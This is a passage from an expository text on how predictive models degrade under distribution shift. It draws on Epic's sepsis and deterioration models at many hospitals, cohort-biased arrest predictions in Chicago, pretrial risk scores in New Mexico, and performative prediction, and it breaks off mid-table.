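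Even a valid guarantee covers only the population that supplied the test cases. Priye and colleagues examined what happens when that population changes, using a system that sorts written requests by purpose and should not assign a category to requests that fit none. They first raised the share of these out-of-scope requests to 30%, which is a label shift. With its old confidence threshold, the system was right in only 75.3% of the cases it decided.

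They could repair this by reweighting the old labelled requests to match the new mixture, then choosing a new threshold. For example, if out-of-scope requests rose from 6.25% to 30% of the total, each old out-of-scope request would count 4.8 times and every other request about 0.75 times. With the exact proportions, precision rose to 93.5%, but the system decided only 45.5% of requests, which left more work for people. The repair also depends on a good estimate of the new mixture. When the researchers had to estimate the proportions, the system decided 68.7% of requests with a precision of 86.7%, below the 90% target.

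They then simulated concept shift by turning some of the system's confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting did not help because the old and new requests looked identical. Only new labels helped, restoring precision to 91.3% at a severity of 5%, with the system deciding about half of all requests. At a severity of 10%, the system could no longer meet the target and passed every request to people.

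Monitoring was too slow to prevent the damage. The researchers labelled 5% of the traffic and checked it at regular intervals, but they detected a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 checked requests only 11.3% of the time. They created this shift artificially, and a real one might be larger and easier to detect. Still, a system can make many bad decisions before its operator has enough evidence to stop it.

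### Outcomes that nobody observed

Even the old data may give a false picture of how well a model works. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan, and a hospital learns a test result only if a doctor ordered the test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and Kleinberg and colleagues faced it with defendants whom judges had jailed. It gets worse when a model moves to a new place, because the kinds of people whose outcomes are missing may be more common there.

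*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) offers a method for this combined problem. The method assumes an evaluator has inputs for everyone at the old hospital, outcomes for the patients whom doctors tested there, and only inputs from the new hospital. It aims to estimate the model's average error at the new hospital before anyone uses it there.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the old hospital has 800 younger and 200 older patients, and that doctors tested 400 of the younger patients and 20 of the older ones. The model made errors on 40 of the younger patients tested and 6 of the older ones, so its error rate among tested patients is 46 out of 420, or 11%. The new hospital has equal numbers of younger and older patients.

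Each tested patient has to stand in for similar patients who had no test, and also for the new hospital's mix of ages. The weight is therefore

(share of such patients at the new hospital ÷ share at the old one) × (1 ÷ chance of a test).

The weight is (0.5 ÷ 0.2) × (1 ÷ 0.1) = 25 for older patients and (0.5 ÷ 0.8) × (1 ÷ 0.5) = 1.25 for younger patients. The weighted number of errors is 6 × 25 + 40 × 1.25 = 200, out of a weighted total of 1,000 patients. The forecast error rate is therefore 20%, almost twice the rate among the tested patients.

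Weights this large make the estimate unstable, since one more mistake about an older patient would add 2.5 percentage points. Ulichney and Coston therefore add a second model, which predicts the first model's error from a patient's inputs. They average its predictions over the new hospital's patients, then correct that average using the weighted cases from the old hospital. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the fitted parts, so modest errors in each part produce a much smaller bias.

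The method depends on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded inputs, those whom doctors tested have the same risk as those they did not test.
- Patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every type of patient had some chance of a test.
- No type of patient at the new hospital is absent, or nearly absent, at the old one.

Researchers can use the data to partly check the third assumption, but not to test the first two. The first fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell in a way that nobody records. The second rules out concept shift.

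Ulichney and Coston tried the method on an American database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions. They trained a model at one hospital and forecast its error at three others, whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. In the first experiment, they used real patient inputs but simulated the outcomes and the decisions about whom to test, so they knew the model's true error. The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals, but one of the simpler methods had about the same overall error at two of them. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method had the lowest overall error.

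The second experiment used real laboratory orders. At two of the hospitals, the combined method's error forecast for one marker of heart strain was clearly higher than the unadjusted figure. The untested patients have no results, so nobody can check which was right. The researchers also ran simulations that broke the first two assumptions, and every method they tried became more biased as the violations grew.

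### Splitting a drop into its causes

Once some outcomes from the new place are available, an analyst can ask why performance fell. Cai and colleagues do this for the employment model that was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. They train a second model to guess which state a person comes from. People whom it cannot place confidently are of types common to both states, so the researchers give them more weight and use them as a shared population. They then calculate four accuracies in order:

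1. everyone in West Virginia
2. the shared population, with West Virginia's outcomes
3. the shared population, with Maryland's outcomes
4. everyone in Maryland.

The fall from the first to the second, 0.78 percentage points, comes from a greater share of people who were already hard to classify. The fall from the second to the third, 6.29 points, comes from a change in the link between inputs and employment, since the types of people are the same in both. The last fall, 1.35 points, comes from types of people who are rare in West Virginia. The standard errors were roughly 1 point or less, so only the 6.29-point fall is clearly different from zero.

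The researchers knew the cause because they had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia's data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An analyst who had assumed covariate shift and reweighted the old data would not have addressed the missing input.

In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was applied to the general population. Almost the entire drop in accuracy, 17.2 points, came from types of people the model had rarely or never seen. Collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but had too many young ones, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

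The method diagnoses a drop in performance after someone has measured it, so it cannot forecast one. It also needs some overlap between the two populations. It is useful in practice because labelling enough cases to diagnose a model usually costs less than labelling enough to train a new one.

### Which changes permit a forecast

A forecast is possible when something measurable before deployment determines the new performance. What an evaluator needs depends on what has changed.

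| What changes | Data needed for a forecast | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the frequency of the outcome | Old labelled cases, and either the new frequency or enough new inputs to estimate it | Cases with the same outcome look different in the new place |
| Only the mix of inputs | Old labelled cases and new inputs | Some new types of people are missing from the old data |
| The mix of inputs, with outcomes known only for selected people | The same, plus inputs for the old cases without outcomes | Unrecorded facts influenced who was selected |
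| The link between inputs and outcomes | Labelled cases from the new place | Too few cases, or cases that are not typical |

An evaluator can use the agreement method without specifying which kind of change has occurred, but the method needs several neural networks and cannot detect a change in outcomes that does not affect the inputs. The first three rows of the table all depend on something staying the same. An evaluator cannot confirm this from new inputs, but may have good reason to believe it from other information, such as a known outbreak of a familiar disease.

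Without such reasons, the evaluator needs a random sample of labelled cases from the new place. A hospital that used only the patients its doctors had already chosen to test could collect thousands of cases and still misjudge the algorithm's performance.

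## What happened when hospital models met new patients and later years

Hospitals are a good place to check forecasts of performance, because many run the same commercial model and later learn which patients became ill. Hundreds of American hospitals use models from Epic, the patient-records company, and researchers at some of them have compared the scores with patients' outcomes. Their results are the best-measured record of how one unchanged model performs in many populations.

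### One company's models at many hospitals

Patel and colleagues collected 22 independent tests of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. They averaged the AUROCs for each model and compared the averages with Epic's own figures. Where the number of sites is known, Epic's figures came from one to three sites.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Independent average | Lowest and highest site |
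|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care for a ward patient (deterioration index) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63, 0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54, 0.72 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51, 0.76 |
| Death within about a year (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71, 0.82 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58, 0.65 |

The deterioration index did almost exactly as well on average as Epic had reported. A model that predicts deaths in intensive care scored 0.89, close to Epic's reported 0.90, though only one independent study tested it. The sepsis model did far worse than Epic had reported, and its score was below Epic's range at all 11 sites that tested it.

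The averages hide large differences between sites. Patel and colleagues measured these with I², the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between sites rather than from chance in which patients each site happened to see. It was at least 93% for all five models in the table, and 99.7% for the sepsis model. The formula is

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q,

where k is the number of sites. To get Q, the analyst takes each site's distance from the average, squares it, divides by the square of that site's standard error, and adds up the results. Chance alone would make Q about k − 1.

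Suppose two hospitals report AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.01. Each is 0.01 from the average, so Q is 1 + 1 = 2 and I² is 50%. If the hospitals had tested enough patients to reduce the standard errors to 0.002, Q would be 50 and I² 98%, although the AUROCs would still differ by only 0.02. A high I² therefore shows that the differences are real, but they could still be small.

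The sepsis model's results varied widely between hospitals. Patel and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 for the average site. Judging by the spread of the 11 results, a hospital considering the model should expect a wider 95% range of roughly 0.50 to 0.79, from random guessing to the middle of Epic's own range. Even this may be too narrow, because nine of the results come from one hospital network and the other two from the University of Michigan.

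Distance from the original hospitals was a poor guide to how well a model would perform. The readmission model had an AUROC of 0.69 at a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, where the patients and the health system differ from those in the United States. At three hospitals near Duke University in North Carolina, it scored between 0.72 and 0.76. But among 467 Duke patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, it scored 0.51, barely better than chance. A manager at Duke who relied on the good local results would have greatly overestimated how well the model predicted readmission for these patients.

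Similarly, one successful test of the deterioration index on patients with a new disease did not establish that it would work for such patients elsewhere. At the University of Michigan, its AUROC was 0.80 for both Covid-19 patients and everyone else, although the Covid-19 patients were about five times as likely to deteriorate. In another group of 500 Covid-19 patients, its AUROC was 0.63.

These figures may also make the models look somewhat better than they are, since researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. Nearly all of the figures measure how well the models ranked patients by risk. Most of the studies did not report calibration, so much less is known about whether the predicted risks were accurate.

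### Why the first sepsis model disappointed

Epic released its first sepsis model, a logistic regression, in 2018. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been given antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because of the doctor's own order. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give this as one possible reason for the model's poor results. They also point to the outcome Epic used, which did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis.

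Some evidence supports the first explanation. In an earlier study at Michigan, the model's AUROC was 0.62 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began, which is when a warning could have helped most.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two public emergency departments in Houston. The study covered 145,885 visits in 2023 and used the alert threshold of 6 that Epic recommended. Half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis got the alert after the sepsis began. The model gave a warning within the six hours before onset in only 14.7% of the cases the researchers counted, and sepsis followed 7.6% of its alerts within six hours.

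When alerts from any point in the stay were counted, the sensitivity rose to 41.5% and the positive predictive value to 31.4%, although the alerts themselves were the same. A hospital comparing its results with Houston's would have to use the same time window, or it might mistake a difference in counting for a difference in performance.

### The second version at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Each customer had to adopt the correction separately, which weakens the first view's argument that a single correction can fix software for everyone.

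Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it beforehand. To compare the sites, they found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
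| Patients without sepsis who reach that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Patients who develop sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that begin in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version outperformed the old one at all four sites, on every measure and at every threshold. The old version's AUROCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were also much closer to the hospitals' results, although those results varied more.

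AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of alerts were correct there than at Oregon or Emory. This is the prevalence effect described earlier, as sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon. At Michigan, about seven in every eight alerts were false.

The score is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so these figures exclude patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. At a hospital with a slow laboratory, a model could have a good AUROC but give no usable warning for almost a third of the patients it is meant to help.

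All four sites had tuned the model locally, so the study cannot show how much tuning contributed to the improvement. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version at three hospitals around Boston without showing doctors the scores. Over 31,951 stays it had an AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the tuned models. Other changes to the model may therefore explain much of the improvement, though results from one health system are not enough to be sure.

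### Copying a threshold from another hospital

A hospital that installs the model has to choose the score that triggers an alert. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases. If it copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss the sepsis patients whose scores peak between 14 and 36. If those were half of the patients it now catches, sensitivity would fall from 60% to 30%, and 300 more of every 1,000 patients with sepsis would get no warning.

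If Emory copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch at least as many cases as before, but its staff would get more false alerts. They might start to ignore the alerts, including the correct ones. In both cases the model would be working as designed, and its AUROC would be unchanged.

Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25, which caught 62% of cases at the Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied. The same threshold would catch less than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory, because the threshold that catches 60% is below 25 at Michigan and above 25 at Emory.

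Two tests of Epic's end-of-life index, both using a threshold of 45, show how large the effect can be. Among 1,283 Stanford patients with cancer that had spread, the index flagged 63% of those who died within the period studied and 30% of those who did not. Among 215,731 people aged 65 or over in the south-eastern United States, it flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who did not. If only the death rate had differed, these percentages would have been about the same in both groups. But people with advanced cancer tend to score higher whether or not they die soon, so the same threshold does not suit both groups.

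The best threshold can also differ within one health system. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England. The threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients, but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

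### What counts as a correct prediction

Even on the same patients, a model's measured performance depends on how researchers define the outcome. Sepsis has no single test, and Dutta and colleagues compared three common definitions: one popular in research, one for hospital quality reports, and one for public health statistics. They applied all three to the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same model scores.

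| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Research (Sepsis-3) | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Hospital quality (SEP-1) | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Public health (ASE) | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The highest and lowest AUROCs differ by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. Older studies used different definitions, so some of the apparent variation in their results may have had little to do with the patients.

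Researchers also have to decide whether to judge the model once for each hospital stay or each time it produces a score. The sepsis model produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets more than 600. Most studies judge each stay by its highest score. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else.

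This method makes the model look better than it would to a nurse who receives the alerts. If a patient sets off a false alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the false alert does not count. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to trigger a false alert.

Tuttle and colleagues therefore repeated the test at each hour of the stay, taking every patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alerts had silenced later useful ones.

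Other hospitals got better results when they judged each prediction separately. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning may account for some of the difference. The Boston researchers also compared patients at the same hour of their stays, which is a harder test for the model than comparing a new arrival with someone who has been stable for days. A hospital manager told that the model has an AUROC of 0.86 could reasonably expect either a fairly useful alarm or a nearly useless one, depending on what the figure measures.

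### Four unchanged systems over two years

Most of these studies compare places, but Kopanitsa followed four systems in one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds in that time. The table shows results from the tests before deployment, the first six months of use, and the later months.

| System and task | AUROC | Calibration slope |
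|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: poor outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In its first six months, System A ranked patients nearly as well as it had in testing, but its calibration slope had already fallen from 1.01 to 0.88, and it later fell to 0.71. If System A gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the true ratio would be about 7.6 at a slope of 0.88 (10 to the power of 0.88) and about 5.1 at 0.71. A ward that sent a team to every patient above a certain predicted risk would have been relying on increasingly inaccurate risk estimates.

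System D's AUROC fell the most, by 0.07, but its calibration slope fell less than those of A and B. So calibration is not always the main problem, even within one organisation.

The decline was gradual in all four systems. Its link with missing and late data was strongest in System A, where the standardised coefficients for the calibration slope were −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late data. The coefficient for changes in patients' age, sex and similar characteristics was −0.05, which could easily be due to chance. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results that had not come back in time, and notes that staff had not yet completed.

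A hospital model's predictions might get worse if nurses began entering blood pressures an hour later, even if the model and the patient population stayed the same. Comparing patients' ages or diagnoses would not reveal the cause.

The evidence has limits, however. All four systems belonged to one organisation, and Kopanitsa anonymised them, so other researchers cannot check whether something peculiar to one product explains its decline. Missing data and poor calibration both increased over time, but with only 18 to 24 months of observations per system, it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. The patients also hardly changed. In System A, for example, the share with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if the patients changed a great deal, as they did in the pandemic.

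A model can also appear to get worse because its warnings are helping patients. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the warning will look like a false alarm. Kopanitsa did not model this effect.

### Other evidence on ageing models

Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the sepsis model's performance at Mass General Brigham over about six months. This is consistent with Kopanitsa's results, because Dutta's team looked for drift in weekly measures of ranking, and System A's AUROC also barely moved in its first six months. Their check could have missed a similar fall in calibration.

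A model of severe tooth loss ranked people by risk almost as well in later years, but its calibration worsened. The model uses answers to a national American health survey rather than hospital records. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports that researchers built it on data from 2016 and applied it unchanged to later years. By 2024 its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks people, had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850. But the model now overstated the risk, with 79 actual cases for every 100 it predicted, compared with 101 in 2016. When the researchers applied it to a different national survey, its AUROC was 0.868, but it understated the risk, with 135 actual cases for every 100 predicted.

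Retraining can prevent some of this. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several years of use for a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. The calibration intercept, ideally 0, was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 without any. On the usual definition, an intercept of 0.321 means that the true odds of admission were about 38% higher than predicted, so a child with a predicted chance of 20% had a true chance of about 26%. Without retraining, the model became less reliable for planning beds, but its Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose only from 0.113 to 0.123.

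Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported that models got worse with time in 91% of the cases they tested. People who think that models inevitably decay often cite this figure. The researchers paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets, for 128 combinations, and ran many simulated deployments of each. In each one, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date, and divided its later error by its error at the start.

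Only four of the 32 datasets behind the 91% figure came from a hospital, and those were about how long patients waited for an examination, not their health. Fifteen were about flight delays, 11 about share prices and two about the weather. The researchers also did not state how much worse a model had to get before they counted it as degraded. A model whose error rose by a few per cent and one whose error tripled might both be in the 91%, so the figure does not mean that 91% of deployed AI systems fail.

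Different models aged differently on the same data. On one of the weather datasets, a neural network did well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate for several years. The researchers had avoided data with sudden changes, so the weather itself did not explain the breakdown. Monitoring only the incoming data would not have shown which of the two models was likely to fail.

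### How much hospitals could have known in advance

Some of these results were foreseeable. The sepsis model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those they develop during a long, complicated stay. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department had the highest AUROCs. Four systems are too few to establish a pattern, but Dutta and colleagues found the same thing within one system, where the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with many complicated long-stay patients could have expected the model to do worse there than at a community hospital.

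Comparing the two versions of the sepsis model at one or two hospitals was also enough to predict which would do better elsewhere, since the second version did better at every hospital. Similarly, image classifiers that did better in one setting usually did better in another. The sepsis result is also good evidence that people can measure and correct a learned model's faults.

Hospitals could rarely work out how large the problem was. Epic's figures were almost exactly right for the deterioration index but far too high for the first sepsis model, and a customer had no obvious way to tell which to believe. The second view therefore seems right about the results at a particular hospital, though the differences were not arbitrary. Researchers could often suggest sensible reasons for them afterwards, such as late blood tests or sicker patients.

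Rules written by people would have had the same problem. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared traditional sepsis scores with learned models across nine departments of one hospital. The traditional scores add up points for a few signs of illness, and they ranked patients less well in departments where those signs were weakly related to sepsis. The learned models' performance varied less between departments. Of all the measurements examined, only lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was associated with sepsis in every department.

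The third view fits the way these systems failed. When vital signs stopped arriving on time, Kopanitsa's four models kept producing scores, and the first sepsis model kept sending alerts about patients whose doctors were already treating them. A doctor without a recent blood pressure reading would probably have taken one. The decline was slow enough for a hospital to notice and correct, but only if someone was comparing the predicted risks with patients' outcomes.

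## Risk scores in a changing society, and scores that change behaviour

A hospital finds out within days whether a patient with a high sepsis score developed sepsis. A score that predicts whether a 17-year-old will have been in trouble with the police by 25 takes years to check, and crime, policing and family life may all change in the meantime. Those changes would have happened even if nobody had built the score. Other changes happen because people act on the score. A court may supervise high-scoring defendants more closely and so prevent some of the missed hearings the score predicted. The difference matters for retraining, because newer data usually help a model catch up with a changing society but can mislead it when actions based on its predictions have altered the data.

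### Children born a decade apart

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,057 people from Chicago to measure how changes in society affect risk predictions. The older group was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger group in the mid-1990s. All had taken part in a long-running study that included home visits when they were young, and the researchers matched them to Illinois arrest records from 1995 to 2020. They trained models on the older group to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger group.

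One model used six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. Another used 35, including aggression, parents' education and neighbourhood crime. The slopes in the table are for lines fitted through zero, so they are roughly the ratio of actual to predicted arrests.

| | Six risk factors | 35 risk factors |
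|---|---|---|
| AUROC, older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUROC, younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Slope, older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Slope, younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction in younger group | 89% | 56% |

If the six-factor model gave someone in the younger group a 40% chance of arrest, the true chance was about 21%. Random forests had much the same problem, so a more flexible model would not have avoided it. Popular accounts of the study give different figures because they refer to different models. Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models* quotes Robert Sampson, one of the researchers, as saying "up to nearly 90 percent", while Sampson (2026) later gave a figure of more than 50%.

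The error arose mainly because arrests in Chicago fell steeply, with the major types down by at least two thirds. Earlier work on the same people attributed the difference between the groups about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing. Leaving out drug arrests, where police have a lot of discretion, barely changed the results.

When the researchers fitted the six-factor model separately to the younger group, the intercept, the constant that sets the baseline risk, fell by enough to cut the odds of arrest by about 60%. Lowering the intercept would have corrected the original model if a general fall in arrests had been the only change, but some of the other weights changed too. The weights for being male and for low self-control hardly moved, but the weight for having a single caregiver rose from 0.16 to 0.68. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver went with a lower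 risk in the older group (−0.50) and a higher risk in the younger one (0.45). These changes are concept shift, and nobody could have corrected for them from the younger group's inputs alone.

The model's ranking of people also got worse, though less than its estimates of their risk. The researchers ranked the younger group twice, once with a model trained on the older group and once with a model trained on the younger group. On average, only 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter of one ranking were in the riskiest quarter of the other, compared with 25% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the models for the younger group were trained on a few hundred people at most.

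Courts usually know more about a defendant than these models did, in particular their criminal record. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, asked how far such records could correct the error, and Montana and colleagues later found that they help somewhat. When the models also used arrests at 17 or 18 to predict arrest between 19 and 24, the slopes were 0.60 and 0.74, so they still overpredicted by about 67% and 35%. The models overpredicted arrests in every racial group, so the error is separate from racial bias.

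The study covered a cross-section of Chicago's young people, so the error might be larger or smaller among defendants. Montana and colleagues point out that judges may also have outdated ideas about who is dangerous. They recommend updating scores more frequently, since agencies often use the same one for ten years or more. From 2003 to 2020, New York City predicted missed court dates with a score it never updated.

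A developer in 2005 might have guessed that falling crime would make the score overpredict arrests. But many of the trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a model trained on the younger group could underpredict arrests for the next one. This supports the second view, at least over a decade or more, because predicting the size and direction of the error would have required forecasting crime, policing and family life.

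### Scores built under old bail rules

Sometimes the direction of the error is easier to foresee. In the last decade many American courts have tried to jail fewer people before trial, and they have often made a risk score central to the reform. Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that these scores produce "zombie predictions". Developers trained them on defendants from the old bail system, so the scores take no account of reforms that make release safer and are likely to overstate the risk. For instance, fewer people may miss their hearings once a court starts sending text-message reminders.

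Suppose that 30% of defendants with a certain score used to miss court, and that reminders prevent a quarter of the missed hearings. The true risk is now 22.5%. A court that imposes strict conditions on anyone with a risk above 25% will keep imposing them on this group, although the group's risk is now below the limit. If reminders help everyone in the same proportion, the AUROC will not reveal the problem.

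This argument is persuasive about reminders, but other parts of a reform can raise risk. A court that jails fewer people releases some defendants whom judges would once have held for reasons missing from the records. These defendants may be riskier than others with the same score, which is the selective labels problem again. The old score may overstate or understate risk, depending on which effect is larger, and a court can find out only by counting outcomes at each score.

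### The same score in two districts

Researchers have done some of this counting for the Public Safety Assessment, one of the most widely used pretrial scores. Its developers built it using about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. A court officer calculates it from nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. It gives one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of new criminal activity, both from 1 to 6, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violence.

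Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, tested a pretrial risk assessment in New Mexico, where 12 of the 13 judicial districts now use it. Among defendants with the lowest risk score for missing court, 90% attended. The share fell with each higher score, to 48.5% among those with the highest. The researchers had reliable enough records to compare two districts.

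| | First District | Thirteenth District |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for missing court | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| Attended court | 65.0% | 78.9% |
| AUROC for new criminal activity | 0.682 | 0.666 |
| No new criminal activity | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| AUROC for violence | 0.611 | 0.574 |
| No violence | 93.8% | 94.4% |

The score ranked defendants by their risk of missing court almost equally well in the two districts, but 35% missed court in the First District and 21% in the Thirteenth. Defendants in the First District had higher scores, by about half a point on average across all those assessed. Attendance fell by about 8 percentage points with each extra point on the score, so the higher scores would explain only about 4 percentage points of the 14-point gap. The rest of the gap probably means that a defendant with a score of 3, for example, was more likely to miss court in the First District than in the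 Thirteenth. The districts may also have differed in supervision, distance from the courthouse or the length of their cases.

Results over time look similar. The first test in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, covered 10,289 cases up to March 2020 and found an AUROC of 0.64 for both missed court dates and new criminal activity. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) extended the test to 22,387 cases up to June 2023. The score ranked people about as well as before, even though the rates at which defendants missed court or faced new charges had changed. The second sample includes the first, so this is a weaker test of stability than two separate samples would be.

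None of this shows whether the scores are zombie predictions. The assessment gives points rather than percentages, and the studies focus on how well the points separate riskier defendants from safer ones. To test Koepke and Robinson's argument, researchers would need to compare the failure rate at each score before and after a reform, among defendants in otherwise similar circumstances. Poor records would make this difficult in much of New Mexico. Severson and colleagues had to drop about 80% of the 53,268 cases they received, in part because jails had kept incomplete lists, some of them handwritten, of whom they released and when.

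The percentages matter because each jurisdiction draws up a table that converts scores into conditions of release, so the same score can bring weekly supervision in one county and none in another. Until April 2023, the highest-risk cells in Bernalillo County's table were labelled "Detain/Max Conditions", and they covered 18% of the defendants in the later study. The county then relabelled them as the highest level of supervision, because it had never intended the score as a recommendation for jail. Koepke and Robinson argue that such tables contain important moral judgments and get too little public scrutiny. A table that seems reasonable where 20% of a group miss court may be too lenient where 35% do.

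Differences between courts can also look like differences between races. Suppose a score of 3 means a 20% risk in one county and a 35% risk in another, for defendants of every race, and most of the second county's defendants are Black. If researchers pooled the counties, a score of 3 would seem to understate the risk for Black defendants and overstate it for white ones. Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, uses a design that helps to separate the effects of court and race. She checks the ranking and calibration of the assessment's score for new arrests separately for each race, among more than 200,000 defendants in a mostly Black Illinois sample and a mostly white Kentucky sample.

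Other tests of the assessment have given mixed results on race. According to Severson and colleagues, an earlier study in Kentucky found differences between racial groups that needed further investigation, while the first Bernalillo County study found no significant differences. They could not test for such differences in their own study because 65% of the records did not give the defendant's race or ethnicity.

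### Predictions that change what they predict

Many scores affect the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true. A prediction can also help prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a hospital gives extra care to a patient it expects to readmit and the care keeps the patient well.

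Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that fixed distribution with one that depends on the model in use. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people make decisions using a model with weights θ. Retraining consists of collecting data from D(θ), fitting a new model to them, deploying it, and repeating. A model is stable if it is already the best fit to the data its use produces, so that retraining returns the same model.

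Suppose a police force predicts how many thefts it will record in a district each week. It would record 10 without a prediction. But it sends patrols according to the predicted number, θ, and for each predicted theft the patrols notice and record another ε thefts. The average outcome is then 10 + εθ. The best new prediction is the latest average, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ. The table starts from a prediction of 0. In the last column the patrols deter thefts, so ε is negative.

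| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
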